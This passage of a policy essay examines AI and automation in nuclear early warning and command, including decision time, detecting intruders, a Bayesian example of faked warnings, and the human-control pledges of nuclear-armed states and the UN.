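Suppose, generously, that automation cut the assessment from four minutes to one and the sending of the order from two minutes to half a minute. In the submarine case, the president would have up to four and a half minutes to decide, instead of none as in the table, provided that the radar reported just as quickly. In the attack from Russia, a president who waited for radar confirmation would gain only a minute and a half, because assessing the satellite data faster does not bring the missiles over the radars' horizon any sooner.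 To gain the other three minutes, the president would have to decide on the satellites' evidence alone.

A quicker assessment would still be useful if officers spent the extra time connecting the right people by telephone. Blair reports that during exercises and real missile launches over the previous decade, notice of emergency conferences often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. An automatic system for finding and connecting advisers could help, and an error in it could not create a false warning of an attack.

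Congress asked for a study of these time limits in 2018. In response, Chambers, Warden and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019). They favour better displays for the president, since in the most hurried cases officers would probably describe the attack by voice or video call. The Air Force was already developing a display tool of this kind.

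Chambers and colleagues give more weight to warning that comes before any launch. During the Cold War, teams across the American government followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces and might have noticed preparations for an attack. This practice has faded, but reviving it could give a president hours to prepare. AI is well suited to sifting large amounts of intelligence for unusual activity, and its mistakes would be less dangerous at this stage because analysts would have time to check its findings.

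Faster analysis might also leave leaders with less time. Participants in a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes worried that AI might encourage quicker decisions and so speed up a conflict. According to the workshop report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the expected gain in decision time has not been tested against other ways of achieving it, some of which may be less risky.

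### How long it takes to find an intruder

A few extra minutes are most useful if officers can use them to find out whether a warning is false. In November 1979 they did this in less than six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in two false alarms, warning crews needed eight minutes to sort through confusing data, and their superiors removed them from duty for taking so long. Software that presented the conflicting data clearly might have helped those crews.

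Finding out why a warning is false takes much longer than recognising that it is false. The Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter mentions a false warning that appeared for six seconds on 28 May 1980, before the failures that June. The staff recognised it as an anomaly and took no action. By 7 June, ten days later, engineers had traced it and the two June failures to one piece of equipment. Even then the cause was in some doubt, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes the failed 46-cent chip as only "supposedly" responsible. Hart and Goldwater's inquiry for the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) took nearly four months. The Pentagon's investigator could never reproduce the failure behind the 1979 alarm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*.

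Nobody was trying to hide in those cases. For intruders who do hide, the best figures come from ordinary organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), by the security company Mandiant, reports that intruders in the company's 2025 investigations had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives the figure for espionage cases as 122 days.

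These figures are an imperfect guide to nuclear command. They include the days before anyone suspected an intrusion, whereas a strange missile warning would start a search at once. The military also watches its nuclear networks more closely than most companies watch theirs. But anyone who broke into a nuclear network would probably be unusually good at hiding.

The gap is so large that these corrections hardly matter. Even if software made the search a thousand times faster, the typical intrusion would take 20 minutes to find and the typical espionage case nearly three hours. Proving that there was no intruder would be even harder.

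A president will therefore almost never know, while missiles may be in the air, whether the warning network is free of intruders. But officers can check within minutes whether an attack appears in several sources that an intruder could not all have reached. The more separate the sources are, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides.

### A worked example

The figures in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of a real attack in some period is 1 in 10,000. Two sensor chains, one using satellites and the other radars, each have a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false report. The chains fail independently, and both now report an attack. How likely is the attack to be real?

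The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies the same approach to nuclear warning, on the grounds that sensors can both miss attacks and report false ones. The formula is:

**Chance that the attack is real = pD ÷ (pD + (1 − p)F)**

Here p is the chance of an attack before any report arrives, D is the chance of getting these reports if there is an attack, and F is the chance of getting them if there is not. For the two chains, D is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and F is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. The resulting chance of an attack, given these reports, is about 99.99 per cent.

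In 100 million such periods, about 10,000 would contain a real attack, and both chains would report 9,801 of them. Of the periods without an attack, both chains would give a false report in about one. An officer who saw both reports would be right 9,801 times out of 9,802.

If the data from both chains passed through the same software, and there were a 1 in 10,000 chance in any period that an intruder made both report falsely, this would add about 10,000 false double reports over the 100 million periods. The officer would see 9,801 real attacks and roughly 10,000 false ones, so the chance that an attack was real would fall to about 49 per cent, slightly worse than with one trustworthy chain alone.

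A third channel, fully separate from that software, detects attacks only 90 per cent of the time and has the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The cases in which it also reports an attack include about 8,821 real attacks and one false alarm, so the chance that the attack is real returns to about 99.99 per cent.

### Changing the inputs

Unless a row says otherwise, two chains report an attack and the figures are those of the example with the intruder.

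| Change | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Each sensor chain gives 100 times fewer false reports | 49% |
| Chance of the intruder's fake is 1 in a million | 99% |
| Chance of the intruder's fake is 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Chance of a real attack is 1 in 100 | 99% |
| Chances of a real attack and of a fake are both 1 in 100 | 50% |
| A separate third channel stays silent | 9% |
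| A third channel reports, but through the same software | 47% |
| A weak but separate third channel reports (50% detection, 1 in 100 false) | 98% |

Making the sensors a hundred times less prone to false reports raises the probability that an attack is real by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Once both chains have reported, the odds of a real attack are roughly the chance of a real attack divided by the chance of a successful fake, so sensor quality hardly matters. The weak third channel helps far more than better sensors because the intruder cannot reach it, while the good third channel does not help because it runs through the same software.

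The crisis rows are relevant to a safeguard the American military relies on. Chambers and colleagues write that officers consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is false. This is sensible in calm times, when a surprise attack is very unlikely. In a crisis an attack is more likely, so officers will be readier to believe a warning, but a hacker who wanted them to believe a fake one would choose the same moment. If the chances of a real attack and a fake warning rise in the same proportion, the crisis does not make the warning more credible.

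A silent third channel is strong evidence against an attack, but a 9 per cent chance of a real nuclear attack would still terrify any president. An intruder might also silence the third channel to make leaders doubt a true warning.

The example simplifies in ways that affect both sides. Real reports contain more than a yes or no, so officers have another chance to detect a clumsy fake by checking whether the number of missiles and their tracks make sense. Real sensors are also never perfectly independent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) includes such dependence between signals in its model of the run-up to Pearl Harbor.

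The answer depends most on the chance of a successful fake, which nobody knows. Official confidence is a poor substitute for data, and the Union of Concerned Scientists uses the space shuttle to illustrate this. Before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights.

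### How automation adds or removes independence

Suppose that new software merges the satellite and radar data and cuts each chain's false reports to a tenth. It also gives intruders more ways in, which doubles the chance of a successful fake from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The chance that an attack is real when both chains report one then falls from 91 per cent to 83 per cent. The software's makers could truthfully advertise far fewer sensor errors even though a warning confirmed by both chains had become less trustworthy.

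Automation could also help catch false warnings. A small program on its own hardware could take raw data straight from the sensors and compare it with what the command posts were displaying. In 1979 and June 1980, it would have detected that the missiles on the screens were absent from the sensor data. Officers made that comparison themselves, but a program could make it every second, around the clock. It would need different code and different suppliers from the main system, or one intrusion might corrupt both.

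Extra warning sources are not always independent. Hayes notes that the American network for warning troops of short-range missiles is formally separate from the strategic warning network, but both use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations. If the two networks agreed, officers would learn little about whether someone had tampered with the satellite data.

The United States also has sensors in space that detect nuclear explosions. These rely on different evidence from the missile-warning sensors and would make a good third channel if their data travelled separately. But they cannot detect an attack until a warhead explodes, so they help only if the president is willing to wait until then.

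### What is known about AI and accuracy

Shaw and colleagues give the most detailed optimistic case. Many of the specialists they interviewed in 2025 expected warnings to become more reliable because there would be more sensors, some of them on uncrewed vehicles, and AI would combine their data.

The worked example shows that more sensors would help if they were separate from the existing ones. The rest of the case for automation is a forecast. Shaw and colleagues give no measurements of how often an AI warning system would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. Saltini and colleagues write that "we can assume" AI will reduce false positives and speed up confirmation, which they infer from official plans and the work of research centres.

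Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was building for the US Space Force in 2024. It is meant to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and identify connections that analysts might miss.

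Neither account includes results. Even a lower rate of false tracks would not settle the question unless the program also missed no more real launches than before.

Better classification of sensor data might have prevented some past false alarms. A program trained to recognise sunlight on high cloud might have rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983, and one trained to recognise falling rocket bodies might have prevented the false radar report of October 1979. The larger American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers downstream of the sensors, so even perfect classification of sensor data would not have prevented them.

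Chambers and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch large numbers of ICBMs when there was no threat. They point out that staff recognized every past false warning as false before it reached a presidential decision, and that engineers have added safeguards since. They also argue that even a president who received a false assessment would seldom have a good reason to order such a strike. These arguments are persuasive about accidents like those in the past, but much less so about a deliberately faked warning, which they list as an additional risk.

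Outsiders cannot tell whether the current system is improving. According to Hayes, the military scores its theatre missile warnings on ten measures, but the measures are blacked out in the released version of STRATCOM's 2011 instruction. No recent public figures show how many events the sensors detect and the crews dismiss each day.

### No real attacks to learn from

A machine-learning program needs examples, and there are plenty of missile launches from which it could learn part of the job, namely what a rocket plume looks like and how various missiles fly. Hayes cites six to twenty launches during an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the infrared satellites. Even six a day would be more than 2,000 a year, and in recent wars armies have sometimes fired hundreds of missiles in a day.

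An automated system could not learn from past records what a nuclear attack looks like, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Good results at telling a missile from a glare of sunlight are weak evidence that a system can judge whether forty missiles are the start of a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, real data is available and people can oversee it, and riskiest where the stakes are high and reliable data is scarce. By that standard, AI is fairly well suited to recognising a launch but risky for recognising a nuclear attack.

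The shortage affects testing as well as training. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program misses no more than one attack in a hundred, testers would need about 300 attacks and the program would have to detect all of them. To show that it gives a false warning no more than once in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Replaying old sensor data would speed this up, but only for the kinds of false signal that have already occurred. Neither test would measure the chance of a successful fake, which depends on what an adversary knows and when it chooses to act.

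Engineers can fill the gap with synthetic data. Shaw and colleagues propose standards for producing it, which could ensure that simulated missiles obey the laws of physics and simulated sensors have realistic faults. Governments might discuss these standards with their rivals to reduce risk.

The harder choice is what kind of attack to simulate. If engineers shared Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and so simulated only large attacks, their program might dismiss a small real attack and mistake a large fake one for real. Testing it on more of the same simulated data would not reveal the mistake.

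## What nuclear-armed governments have decided

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea. None of the seven has promised to keep AI out of missile warning or planning, and the United States is funding more of it. The pledges differ considerably in wording, and therefore in how much automation they rule out.

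### American promises and law

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. STRATCOM repeated this promise to the Senate in 2025. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to missile warnings and lists of options. It also rules out automatic launch, including Lowther and McGiffin's design.

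The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" covers weapons that attack targets, and requires a human operator to select and authorise each target. If the human is only "on the loop", the machine acts by itself and the operator can stop it. Neither idea fits missile warning very well, because an officer who watches a program identify a rocket plume isn't authorising anything.

Congress added a narrower rule to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle does not cover the warning or advice the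 president receives before deciding.

Congress wrote that AI could strengthen the security of early-warning and communication networks and make planning more efficient. It also called for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Congress accepted both the speed argument and the critics' main worry in the same section, but did not require anyone to report on how the two were being balanced. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It may be the first in law, but the posture review came two years earlier.

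The Trump administration renewed the promise in May 2026, in its report to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The report said the administration would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but omitted the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". This may be only a change in drafting. Read strictly, though, the older text required a person at every critical step, while the newer text might require only one person somewhere between the sensors and the president.

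The Pentagon is also reviewing its nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that officials plan to rely more on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, and may put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces before they can inflict their full damage. The disclosed plans concern weapons and targets rather than AI, but they bear on the dispute in two ways. STRATCOM's planning tools would be most useful for decisions such as those about limited strikes. Damage limitation also includes disabling enemy forces without explosives, which presumably covers hacking, so the United States would have less reason to break into a rival's nuclear command system if it relied less on damage limitation.

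### The American modernisation programme

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that keeping the old American network running and replacing it will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Engineers are only now converting many of its analogue parts to digital. Like Lin, Hays expects this to expose the network to new kinds of attack, though he thinks it could also make the network faster and more resilient. He wants strong cyber defences throughout the network, including the satellites and the supply chain.

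Hays also worries that other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities for NC3, although STRATCOM's commander leads the work and has a dedicated centre for it. This could make the network harder to defend, because each office may check only its own part and miss a weakness in how the parts fit together. Commanders must by law assess whether the whole system could operate through a cyberattack, which should help if they can make the separate offices fix any weaknesses found.

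The Federation of American Scientists says the American military is probably exploring machine learning alongside its rule-based warning software. Participants in the federation's February 2025 workshop thought much of the American system was too old to support newer AI in operations. They saw less risk in using it for maintenance and logistics.

STRATCOM has since spoken more confidently about AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was referring to analyzing large streams of data. STRATCOM's mission includes planning and intelligence, so the remark does not show that it now uses machine learning to judge missile warnings.

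American policy therefore favours faster software and rejects automatic launch. It goes against the advice of NTI's specialists to separate nuclear from conventional systems. In October 2024 STRATCOM's commander said AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

### Britain and France

In August 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in promising to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Britain had promised that June to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. The wording allows AI in those systems. It is also hard to reconcile with the sealed letters on British submarines if a prime minister uses one to leave the decision to the commander, who is not a political leader.

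Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its own between submarines and aircraft. Neither has missiles in silos, so both can wait for an attack to be confirmed without losing the weapons they need to retaliate, provided that orders still get through. They made these choices long before anyone worried much about hackers, but the result is close to what advocates of longer decision time want.

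### Russia

In its report to the 2026 treaty conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Much of the report repeats older policy documents, according to *Messages from Moscow* in the newsletter strategicsimplicity, so it is weak evidence of any new decision.

Russia can say that human judgement plays the decisive role in a nuclear launch and still keep Perimeter. Even if no one in the bunker can refuse to launch, Russian officials could argue that the general staff exercised that judgement when it switched the system on.

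In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The complaint is reasonable, since participants in the American workshop could not say exactly what the term means either. But by rejecting the available terms without offering better ones, Russia also makes its own promise harder to test.

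### China's pledge and its move towards launch on warning

China said in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". A hacker's launch order would be an unauthorised action, so the promise may indirectly cover cyberattacks, but it does not mention missile warning.

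Chinese nuclear policy seems to be changing most in its approach to warning. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. In recent years it has built three large fields of missile silos and added warning satellites and radars. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", which amounts to launch under attack. China has not announced such a policy, so the evidence for it comes largely from American assessments and satellite images.

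Planning to launch on warning would give Chinese leaders a problem American presidents already have, which is deciding whether to launch on a warning that may be false. An intruder who faked an attack could lead China to break its no-first-use pledge while its leaders believed they were keeping it. China's officers also have less experience of their warning network's errors than American officers do of theirs. Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellites in 1983 partly because they were new, but an officer whose country had just spent heavily on better sensors might be more inclined to trust them.

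India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has also stated its support for this principle.

### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the American, British and French promise because it covers only the decision. A program could detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a response without violating the statement. A government might even claim that leaders who set the conditions for an automatic launch had kept control of the decision, although few people would find that convincing.

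In September 2026 the two countries went further, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel covers military software, either government could use it to ask about the other's strange behaviour before assuming an attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders want humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch would certainly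 be a major military action, but a missile warning probably would not. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Nuclear-armed governments have made less progress on giving notice of missile tests. On 6 July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific after giving countries in the region short notice. The United States and 40 other countries responded in August by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Such notices could provide the data for the shared list of launches that NTI has proposed.

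### The United Nations vote

Mexico led the UN General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, Pakistan, India and China, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

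The UN General Assembly's non-binding *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they carry them out.

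France gave the three Western nuclear powers' reasons in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). They thought the resolution did not give enough weight to the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their promise of human control. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. China only abstained, but its reasoning was similar, according to RSIS. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command and ignored differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose.

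The Western complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions that AI could help with disarmament, for example in verification, but not that it might improve missile warning. But the resolution does not forbid AI in warning systems, so the omission seems a weak reason to vote against a principle that all three governments accept. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct, and the American record supports this. In 2025 the United States and only four other states also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the text might lead to a "global governance regime".

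Switzerland raised the objection most relevant to hacking. It voted for resolution 80/23 but abstained on a paragraph that lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the inherent limitations of AI. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. The objection has merit, because intruders can break into any computer. The paragraph would have been stronger if it had named poisoned data and crafted inputs, which are specific to machine learning.

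Egypt supported the text but regretted that Mexico had weakened it considerably to win over the nuclear-armed states, which rejected it anyway. Diplomats tried again at the treaty conference in spring 2026, but InDepthNews reports that the final draft dropped its language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The conference then failed to agree on any document, chiefly because of a dispute over Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

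### What the texts leave open

| Text | Does it exclude automatic launch? | Does it cover warning and decision support? | Does it mention cyberattack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where "critical to informing" the president | Not in the pledge |
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Yes | Encourages AI in warning and planning | Indirectly, as a risk that assets "can be compromised" |
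| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Yes, on a natural reading | No | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Probably | No | Indirectly, through "unauthorized actions" |
| Russian report, 2026 | Not clearly | Possibly, through human "judgment" | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "exploitation or intrusion" |

None of these texts forbids launch under attack. They also permit predelegation, since a commander with advance authority to launch is still a human. A president with four minutes to act on a corrupted warning could order a launch and still comply with all of them.

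In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican's invitation issued the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty against "reckless" uses of AI in nuclear operations, for measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure, and for fail-safe reviews. No government has to act on the declaration, but it is more specific about hacking than the governments' own pledges and connects cybersecurity more clearly with human control.

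### Whether a pledge matters if nobody can check it

A rival cannot verify any of these promises from outside. Satellite photographs show silos, but not whether a person or a program decides to launch after a warning. Even if a government let inspectors examine its software, it could install a different version after they left. Participants in the American workshop feared that governments would suspect a rival of connecting its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A pledge would do little to reduce that suspicion in a crisis.

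Defenders of pledges can reply that the promises still affect what a country designs and buys. The workshop's participants saw an opportunity because the United States had done little of its modernisation and could still design in limits on AI. If the rules require a human action before a launch, engineers can build a physical switch that software cannot bypass. Removing the switch later would take new equipment, money from Congress and the cooperation of many people, any of whom could object that this was illegal.

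This is a plausible account of how a pledge could work, but there is little public evidence that it has worked so far. The 2022 pledge has shaped official statements, and its wording barely changed under a new president. But it had apparently not shaped the rules for choosing software by February 2025, about two months after section 1638 became law. At that time, the workshop's participants knew of no American guidance or measures for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command.

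The pledge is also much easier to turn into a specification for a launch switch than for a warning system. An engineer told to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president could comply by adding a button marked "confirm". A useful requirement would be more exact. For example, officers might have to see the raw sensor data beside the program's conclusion, or be able to assess an attack with the program switched off. The federation recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine of this kind.

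The reply is weaker for Russia and China, where no independent legislature or auditor could hold the armed forces to a promise. Their leaders' reluctance to give up control of nuclear weapons is probably a better safeguard than anything they have signed.
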